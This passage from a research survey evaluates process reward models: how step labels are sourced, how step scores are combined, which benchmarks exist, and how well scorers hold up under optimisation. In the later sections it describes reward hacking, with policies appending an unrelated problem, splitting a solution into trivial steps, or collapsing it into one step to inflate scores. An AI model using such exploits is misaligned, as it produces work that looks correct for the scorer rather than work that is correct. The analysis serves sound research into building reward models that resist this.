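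Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of filter on 860,000 solutions, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. First they trained a separate reward model on each source of labels and tested each one on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a maths solution, if there is one.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 |
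| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best result with less than a third of the data. They covered only problems from the MATH dataset, yet the reward model trained on them also did best on harder competition problems.

The team then kept only the solutions where sampling and the AI judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of the 860,000. A reward model trained on these was much better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. So in this test, the main benefit of filtering over using the judge alone was that the reward model needed less training data.

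There is better evidence that the combination improves on the judge alone. The team's final 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The much larger judge that had helped filter those labels scored 61.2 itself. It seems unlikely that the smaller model did so well just by copying the judge, although its specialised maths training may also have helped.

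Before filtering, pass/fail labels and labels based on the proportion of successful continuations gave similar results, but after filtering, pass/fail labels were substantially better. A correct step can get a proportion label of 0.6 just because the problem is hard, which blurs the difference between right and wrong steps.

Discarding the solutions on which two sources disagree probably removes many of the hardest ones, leaving the reward model with fewer examples of the mistakes that are most difficult to spot.

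### Training on several domains

Most step labels come from maths, and reward models trained on them help little in other subjects. Zeng and colleagues measured this with weighted majority voting, which samples several solutions, adds up the reward model's scores for each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With 16 solutions per question, a leading maths reward model raised maths accuracy to 67.2%, from 62.4% with ordinary majority voting. Across the other 13 subjects, it raised accuracy only from 56.6% to 57.3%, and in history by only 0.2 points.

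VersaPRM is a maths reward model that was trained further on a new set of 84,098 solutions to questions in 14 subjects, including law, biology and philosophy. It did better in every subject than the maths reward models it was compared with. In law it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the leading maths model.

These gains could have come from more data or from adapting to multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained one reward model on only the maths data and another on a random sample of the same size from all the subjects. The mixed sample gave better results outside maths and slightly better results in maths. Since both reward models started from the same model and used the same amount of data, this is unusually clear evidence that variety helps.

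However, this is mainly evidence about coverage. The test questions came from the same collection and subjects as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show how VersaPRM would handle a subject it had never seen. The team also didn't train a policy against VersaPRM. Varied labels couldn't fully make up for missing knowledge either. A version built on a model specialised in maths did worse, which the researchers attribute to its limited general knowledge.

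Planning puzzles are a more distant source of variety. Pisano and Navigli report that adding steps from their puzzles to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd substantially improved reward models on both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning. Perhaps learning to recognise an illegal move in a puzzle helps a reward model recognise an invalid step in an argument.

### Turning step scores into one number

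To choose between whole solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into one score, and different rules for doing so can produce opposite rankings. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.9, and another has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Multiplying the scores gives 0.35 for the first solution and 0.49 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Using the lowest score instead gives 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

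The product makes sense if each score is an accurate probability that the step is correct, given that all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is correct, and ten slightly doubtful steps can be riskier than three. But if the reward model never gives a score above 0.9, the product penalises long solutions even when every step is clearly correct. The minimum avoids this, but it treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as one with five equally doubtful steps.

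The product also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Merging the ten steps into five, each still scoring 0.9, would raise the product from 0.35 to 0.59 without changing the reasoning. Many methods split solutions at blank lines, so a policy trained on the product could increase its reward by using fewer blank lines.

The product and the minimum don't suit step scores that predict future success. The steps of the pen solution would score 0.625, 1 and 1, so both rules give 0.625 even though the solution reaches the right answer. The last score, 1, reflects the repair. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for reward models trained on sampled continuations, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or AI judges. Zeng and colleagues, who used labels from an AI judge, likewise got better results with the minimum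 than with the average or the last score.

### Process rewards that failed

Even a sensible step score may not help a policy learn. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen models on two kinds of logic problem. In one, the model had to work out the price of a restaurant dish from a chain of price comparisons. In the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of if-then rules. Half of the problems had no valid solution, which the model was supposed to recognise.

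The researchers tried many process rewards. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and with explicit markers. They scored the steps using an AI judge, comparisons of intermediate values with the correct ones, and measures of the model's uncertainty. They also varied how they combined the step rewards with the reward for the final answer. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either kind of problem.

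Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because matching intermediate values is an exact check. The step rewards may have measured the wrong thing. The price problems included irrelevant statements, so a model could take a correct step that didn't help answer the question, such as calculating the price of an unrelated dish.

The models may also have produced too few good solutions to learn from. Before training, they solved less than 1% of the answerable price problems. With rewards for final answers alone, all three learned to reply "Unknown" every time, which was right for half the problems. Adding one complete correct solution to each group of sampled answers raised the best model's accuracy on the price problems from 50% to 99.3%. That model had 1.7 billion parameters, the same as one of the policies that benefited from step rewards in *FaithMed*, so small size alone doesn't explain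 why the process rewards failed.

The researchers also found that any plausible step reward was specific to one kind of problem, which is a serious obstacle to a reward model meant to score reasoning in general. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for choosing between solutions or guiding a search, but the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards sometimes work better there, and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. Rewarding the text of a model's reasoning can also teach the model to write steps that look right, whether or not they contributed to the answer.

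## Evaluating step scores across different kinds of task

A process reward model that works well on maths problems may be useless for a coding agent or a robot, so developers need to test one before relying on it. They would want to know five things. Can it find the step where a solution goes wrong? Does a score of 0.7 mean the same at step 3 as at step 30? Does a cutoff for "wrong" that works in maths also work in biology? Does using its scores to select answers or train policies improve the results? Do the scores stay accurate when a policy optimises against them? Existing benchmarks mostly address the first question, and most cover only maths.

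### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) is the usual test of how well a scorer locates errors. It has 3,400 maths problems, mostly from competitions, each with a step-by-step solution in which people marked the earliest error, if there was one. The scorer has to identify that step or report that every step is correct. Identifying a nearby step counts as a failure.

If a_f is the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and a_s its accuracy on sound ones, its result is the harmonic mean of the two:

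$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f+a_s}$$

If a scorer is 60% accurate on flawed solutions and 90% accurate on sound ones, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.72. A scorer that never flags an error is right about every sound solution and wrong about every flawed one, so it scores 0, although its plain average would be 0.5. A scorer that flags the first step of every solution also scores 0, because it is wrong about every sound one.

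Among solutions with the right final answer, the share in which human labellers found a wrong step ranged from 3.5% in one of the benchmark's four subsets to 51.8% in Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems.

ProcessBench stops at the first error because later steps may depend on it. If a solver gets a total wrong and then subtracts from it accurately, it isn't clear whether the subtraction step should count as correct. But a test that stops there can't measure how a scorer scores the steps where a solver corrects its own mistake.

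*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises early results in which process reward models often did worse on hard problems than general language models prompted to criticise each step. That is no longer generally true in maths. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 process reward models scored 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench. GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 when it answered directly and 80.1 when it could reason at length first. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.4 and 84.4 respectively.

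### Different labels for the same step

ProcessBench treats a true but pointless step as correct, whereas *PRMBench* (2025) counts it as a fault. PRMBench tests whether a scorer detects redundant steps and various types of error, and whether it is sensitive to details such as a condition the solver overlooked. A scorer trained to accept every true step should therefore do well on ProcessBench and badly on PRMBench's redundancy items, even when it judges steps exactly as it was trained to.

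The errors also come from different sources. According to Sun and colleagues, PRMBench had language models write wrong steps of preset types, which people then checked, whereas ProcessBench uses mistakes that models made while trying to solve the problem. Writing errors deliberately ensures that rare types appear, but these errors may differ from a solver's own mistakes and perhaps be easier to spot.

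*MPBench* (2025), which covers problems with images as well as text, includes a test of every step, not just the first error. The test averages two F1 scores, one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying wrong ones. If 90% of steps are correct, a scorer that approves everything gets an F1 of 0.95 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, for an average of about 0.47. The same scorer would get 0 on ProcessBench, so results on the two scales can't be compared.

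### Science and logic

Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben to apply the first-error test outside maths. It has 3,595 solutions by 15 language models, in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution and gave a reason for their choice. If they disagreed, they had two rounds to read one another's reasons and change their minds. The team discarded about 15% of the solutions, including those on which no two annotators agreed, so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest steps to judge.

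The table shows some of the results. The language models answered directly, without extended reasoning.

| Scorer | Training | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Maths | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | Includes planning puzzles | 73.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Maths | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 14 subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 72.7 | 50.1 |
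| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General | 83.4 | 63.8 |

Training on varied subjects seems to help. VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues' reward model, came close to a maths model nine times its size. Its scores were uneven, with 54.2 on analogies but only 11.3 on deduction. Training on Pisano and Navigli's planning puzzles made much less difference, at least compared with the maths model of the same size. These models differ in more than their training subjects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of variety, whereas Zeng and colleagues' own experiment did.

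All the scorers did much worse on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, perhaps because of the length of the solutions as well as the change of subject. Solutions average 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench, and a longer solution gives a scorer more chances to make a mistake. A scorer that wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, independently, would pass 81% of sound solutions with seven steps, but only 65% of those with fourteen. Gemini 3.8 Flash had its two lowest scores on deduction and analogies, the subdomains with the longest solutions. But length can't explain why the maths-trained models' scores fell so much further than Gemini's.

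Sun and colleagues also compared how the four best process reward models and the four best language models failed on flawed solutions. On average, the process reward models missed the first error in 52.7% of these solutions and wrongly flagged an earlier step in 22.7%. The language models missed the first error in 26.6% and wrongly flagged an earlier step in 28.6%. The process reward models did especially badly on false claims about the world, such as an incorrect fact of biology, missing 67.2% of them.

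The researchers call these abilities complementary and suggest combining the two kinds of scorer. That would be a natural use of varied feedback, but the averages are weak evidence that it would help, because a scorer with a stricter cutoff will always overlook fewer errors and raise more false alarms, even if it is otherwise identical. Testing the idea would require checking how often both kinds of scorer fail on the same solutions.

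### Computer use and robots

*CUARewardBench* (2025) tests scorers on agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Each item records one run, with a screenshot of each screen state. Annotators labelled only the key actions as good or bad. The benchmark can't evaluate maths-trained scorers because they accept only text.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, tested how well a range of models that can read images judge individual actions. Their figures imply that approving every labelled action would be right about 53% of the time. GPT-5 was right 77.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, only 52.0%. The team's own method reached 81.3%. It divides a run into groups of actions with a common subgoal, such as finding a file, and judges each action in light of the later ones in its group. Later actions can matter a lot because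 a click on the right menu looks the same as a click on the wrong one until the agent uses the menu.

The team also used a newer benchmark, CUAStepBench, which has a label for every action in runs across 177 applications. It should reveal more about routine actions, which a test of key actions misses.

For robots, *Robo2Process* (2026) introduces RoboProcessBench, a benchmark with 12 types of multiple-choice question about images of a robot at work. The answers come mostly from the robot's own records, such as force readings and timestamps. Some questions test whether a model can tell how far a movement has got, and a model that can't is unlikely to give a meaningful score for progress. Before fine-tuning, the best model correctly identified the early, middle or late stage of a movement only 34.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best result for putting three frames in order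 was 22.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised accuracy above 90% for detecting whether the robot was moving, but only to 45.4% for identifying the stage of a movement, and frame ordering didn't improve on the earlier best.

### Scores at different points of a solution

What it takes for scores to be comparable depends on what they mean. Suppose a score is the chance that a run will succeed, given its first t steps, h_t. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and V(h_t) is the true chance, then

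$$\mathbb{E}[V(h_t)]=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y=1\mid h_t)\big]=P(y=1)$$

for every t. Single runs look better or worse as they go on, but the average over all runs should stay at the overall success rate. If it rises steadily, the scorer is rewarding length.

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own scorer. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), predicts before a coding agent has finished whether it will fix a bug. A language model compares several partial runs on the same bug, writes a weighted rubric for them and scores each run against it.

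The team tested whether CER could also serve as a general step scorer by taking one run of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open Nvidia model, on each of 500 bugs and scoring it every ten steps, without comparing it with other runs. The mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final outcomes were the same throughout. In the main experiment, about 59% of randomly picked runs by this model succeeded, so the early scores were probably too low and the later ones far too high.

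Later scores were also less accurate, as measured by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the scorer gave to the actual outcome. Cross-entropy rose from 0.755 to 3.514. Always predicting a 50% chance would give 0.693, so the scores were worse than that even at step 10. A scorer that always gave the actual outcome a 3% chance would have a cross-entropy of about 3.51.

CER avoids the problem in normal use by comparing only partial runs of the same length. If every score in a group is too high by the same amount b, so that s_i = v_i + b, subtracting the group's average removes the error:

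$$s_i-\bar s=v_i-\bar v$$

The drift would cause problems for any method that compares runs of different lengths. A search choosing between a run at step 20 and another at step 80 would tend to favour the longer one. If the reward were the change in score from one step to the next, an agent would gain about 0.42 on average between steps 10 and 100 without doing anything useful.

The average score should stay constant from step to step if scores predict success, but it should fall if they measure correctness. Jia and colleagues, for example, count a solution as flawed from its first error onwards, so the share of solutions without errors can only fall. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing the first error, 95% of solutions are error-free after one step and 60% after ten.

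### Cutoffs that work in one subject and not another

Some process reward models label each step as right or wrong, but others output only a number, so testing whether they find the first error requires a cutoff. For the five models that output only numbers, including VersaPRM, Sun and colleagues set aside 40 solutions from each subdomain, half sound and half flawed. They chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 score on those 40 and applied it to the rest of the subdomain.

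Tuning the cutoff for each subject is justified because it lets the benchmark measure whether a scorer can tell right steps from wrong ones, separately from whether its scores mean the same thing in every subject. Suppose a scorer gives correct steps about 0.8 and wrong steps about 0.3 in maths, so a cutoff of 0.5 works perfectly. In biology, it gives correct steps 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6. It still ranks every correct step above every wrong one, but with the cutoff at 0.5 it would never flag an error and would get an F1 score of 0. A cutoff of 0.75 would restore its perfect score.

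However, it also hides how the scorer would perform in a subject where developers have no labelled solutions, which is where a scorer that transfers between subjects would be most valuable. The main results don't include a run with one cutoff for all nine subdomains. The tuned scores are also hard to compare with those of models that output right or wrong directly, because those models weren't tuned in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored only 3.9 on abductive reasoning (inferring the likeliest cause), and perhaps a different cutoff would have helped. Forty solutions are also few to tune on. With 20 flawed solutions and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the chosen cutoff may partly reflect chance.

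Changing a judge's prompt can have much the same effect as moving its cutoff. Shang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on CUARewardBench with two prompts from earlier research. With the first, it approved 92.3% of good actions and rejected 61.6% of bad ones. With the second, it approved 64.8% and rejected 86.0%. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is 73.9% in both cases, so the second prompt seems to have made GPT-5 stricter without making it better at telling good actions from bad. If developers tune a judge's prompt on one kind of task, the judge may be too strict or too lenient on another.

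Score cutoffs matter when a search abandons any path that scores too low, or when developers filter training data. Best-of-n doesn't need a cutoff because it only compares solutions to the same problem.

### Whether finding errors makes a scorer useful

A scorer can be good at choosing between solutions without being able to locate errors. Suppose it never flags a sound solution but always marks the wrong step in a flawed one. It would score 0 on ProcessBench, but developers could still use its verdicts in best-of-n selection to reject every flawed solution. If they used the same verdicts to reward individual steps, they would penalize the wrong ones.

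A good benchmark score can also overstate how useful a scorer is on hard problems. LSR-Ben has roughly equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions, but a policy attempting a very hard problem may write 49 flawed solutions for every sound one. Suppose a scorer approves 90% of sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at such a problem, it would approve 18 sound solutions and 98 flawed ones, so 84% of the approved solutions would be flawed.

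Direct evidence on the link is scarce. MPBench tests how well a scorer judges step correctness, chooses final answers and guides a search, so researchers can compare all three for the same scorer. *Robo2Process* reports a correlation between process understanding and reward accuracy across 11 open models. Models that did better on five of its question types, including progress and the order of events, tended to make smaller errors when predicting rewards on a separate robot benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.818). More capable models may simply do better on both tests, neither of which involved training a robot.

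Yao and colleagues measured usefulness directly. The table shows how often each method chose a run that fixed the bug when given eight candidates. OpenHands Critic is a reward model trained on other agents' runs, and Adaptive Rubrics uses a language model to write criteria based on the finished runs.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands Critic, first 20 steps | 57.8% | 64.2% |
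| Adaptive Rubrics, finished runs | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| CER, up to 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

CER improved selection even though its scores drift badly with length. The trained critic did no better than chance. Yao and colleagues suspect that such models perform poorly on agents unlike those they were trained on.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well CER scores steps. The other methods selected among eight independent runs, while CER also guided a search that dropped weak partial runs and extended strong ones. CER also had access to lessons that GPT-5.6 Sol had drawn from other bugs in the same benchmark, whose outcomes were known. More than half of the lessons it retrieved came from the same software project as the bug being fixed, so it may do worse on unfamiliar code.

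The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen policy with CER scores for the first 40 steps of each run. The policy fixed 51.6% of test bugs, compared with 44.5% before training and 49.7% after training on the results of software tests. The margin over software tests is small, and the published error bars don't cover variation between training runs. But training with CER used about half as many tokens. The policy did this well even though CER agreed with the software tests on only 60.9% of pairs of runs with different results.

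One reason may be that CER gives the policy something to learn from when the software tests can't. In 43.8% of the groups of eight runs, all the runs passed or all failed, so a reward based only on passing or failing would be the same for every run in the group. In most of these groups, CER still gave the runs different scores, and the policy was trained on those differences. Some of them were probably real, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug. But no software test could confirm them, so the policy would also have been trained on any systematic error by the judge.

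### Step scorers under optimisation

A scorer can pass all these tests on existing solutions and still fail when a policy starts tailoring its solutions to score well. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) criticizes the usual evaluations on these grounds, which test how well a scorer locates errors or ranks existing solutions. It instead proposes building a varied archive of failures, indexed by type, so that developers can see which weaknesses a search has covered. An empty category doesn't show that the scorer is free of that weakness, though, because the search may have missed it.

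*ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways policies exploited step scores and similar rewards during maths training. In one, the policy added another problem to its answer, and the reward model judged that problem instead of the assigned one. The reward model gave perfect scores while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero.

The other two exploits relied on how the method counted steps. Some versions rewarded the share of steps that were correct. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one gets 0.75, but splitting the correct steps into eleven trivial ones raises the score to 11/12, or 0.92. Policies learned to break simple operations into many small steps. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. Policies trained this way put the whole solution into a single step.

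Both these exploits come from the rule that turns step scores into a reward, and at least two of the three designs involved had no step penalty. The exploits would work even if the scorer judged every step correctly, so no score on ProcessBench could have ruled them out. Policies trained with ScalePRM's best scorer still did better on competition maths than policies trained with known answers, so developers can evidently find designs that work.

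Yao and colleagues looked for signs of hacking in their coding agents. Policies trained with CER submitted a fix within the first 40 steps less often than those trained on software tests (27.1% of runs compared with 32.7%), so they weren't giving up early. Policies trained with either reward rarely claimed success without running any program. These results are reassuring about those two tricks but can't rule out others. The bug-fixing results are better evidence because they were measured with software tests, not CER, on bugs the policy hadn't trained on. They aren't entirely independent of the reward, though, because the team chose and weighted the rubric criteria using software-test results from earlier runs on the training bugs.

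The team also derived a condition under which an inaccurate scorer does little harm. If its errors are independent across groups of runs and aren't biased in any direction, averaging over B groups shrinks their effect on each update by a factor of √B. With 16 groups in a batch, as in these experiments, the effect is a quarter as large. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of errors that always push the policy the same way.

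### Unclear steps and several valid routes

Policies can exploit step boundaries, so it matters who draws them. Sun and colleagues found that different models divided their solutions into very uneven steps, from incomplete fragments to long paragraphs combining several inferences. They had a Qwen model insert new breaks before the annotators saw the solutions, and a check of 360 samples suggested this made the steps much more uniform. A policy in training won't necessarily write steps this uniform, so unless developers also reformat its solutions, a scorer may do worse in use than on the benchmark.

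For an agent on a computer, each action is an obvious unit to score but often too small to judge alone. Shang and colleagues address this by scoring both the action and the group of actions it belongs to from 0 to 1, then multiplying the two scores. An action that scores 0.8 in a group that scores 0.4 gets 0.32, so an agent earns little by skilfully completing a subgoal that doesn't help with the task. *Robo2Process* instead sets step boundaries at physical events, such as a gripper touching or releasing an object. These boundaries are harder for a policy to manipulate, but they exist only in tasks that involve contact.

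A different problem arises when an agent can reach the same goal by several routes. Some methods define milestones in advance and reward an agent for reaching them. If the milestones for changing a document's font include opening the format menu, an agent that uses a keyboard shortcut gets no credit for the shortcut. Shang and colleagues derive subgoals from what the agent did, and their scorer can accept a route other than the one it would have selected. They report that adding these scores to the reward for the final outcome improved agents' success on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks.

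The scorer forms the groups from the agent's written account of what it is doing, so a policy might learn to describe aimless clicking as a sensible series of subgoals. The scorer also checks screenshots when it judges each action, which should limit this problem, but only an optimisation test could show by how much.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

| Property | Existing tests | Main gap |
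|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | ProcessBench, PRMBench, MPBench, LSR-Ben, CUARewardBench | Solvers that repair their own mistakes |
| Comparable at different points | Yao and colleagues' check of CER | Benchmark totals don't show drift |
| Cutoffs carry over | LSR-Ben, only after tuning | One cutoff for all subjects |
| Improves selection or training | MPBench for selection, Yao and colleagues for both | Whether benchmark scores predict the gains |
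| Withstands optimisation | ScalePRM's training runs, quality-diversity stress tests | Most tasks outside maths |

Researchers could fill two of these gaps with existing data. LSR-Ben contains many solutions in which every step is correct, so a scorer that measures correctness should give all their steps similar scores. Plotting the scorer's average score by step for these solutions would reveal any drift. Applying the best cutoff for ProcessBench to all nine subdomains would show how much each scorer's performance depends on tuning the cutoff.

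A fixed set of solutions is not enough to test resistance to optimisation, because the policy keeps writing new ones whose steps must also be judged. Planning puzzles make this practical, since Pisano and Navigli's planner can label almost any new move exactly. They already keep one of their 11 kinds of puzzle out of training to test generalisation. Researchers could train a policy against a process reward model on such puzzles and compare the model's scores with the planner's at every stage, much as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. A process reward model that failed this test would be a poor choice for medicine or law, where no planner could check its scores.
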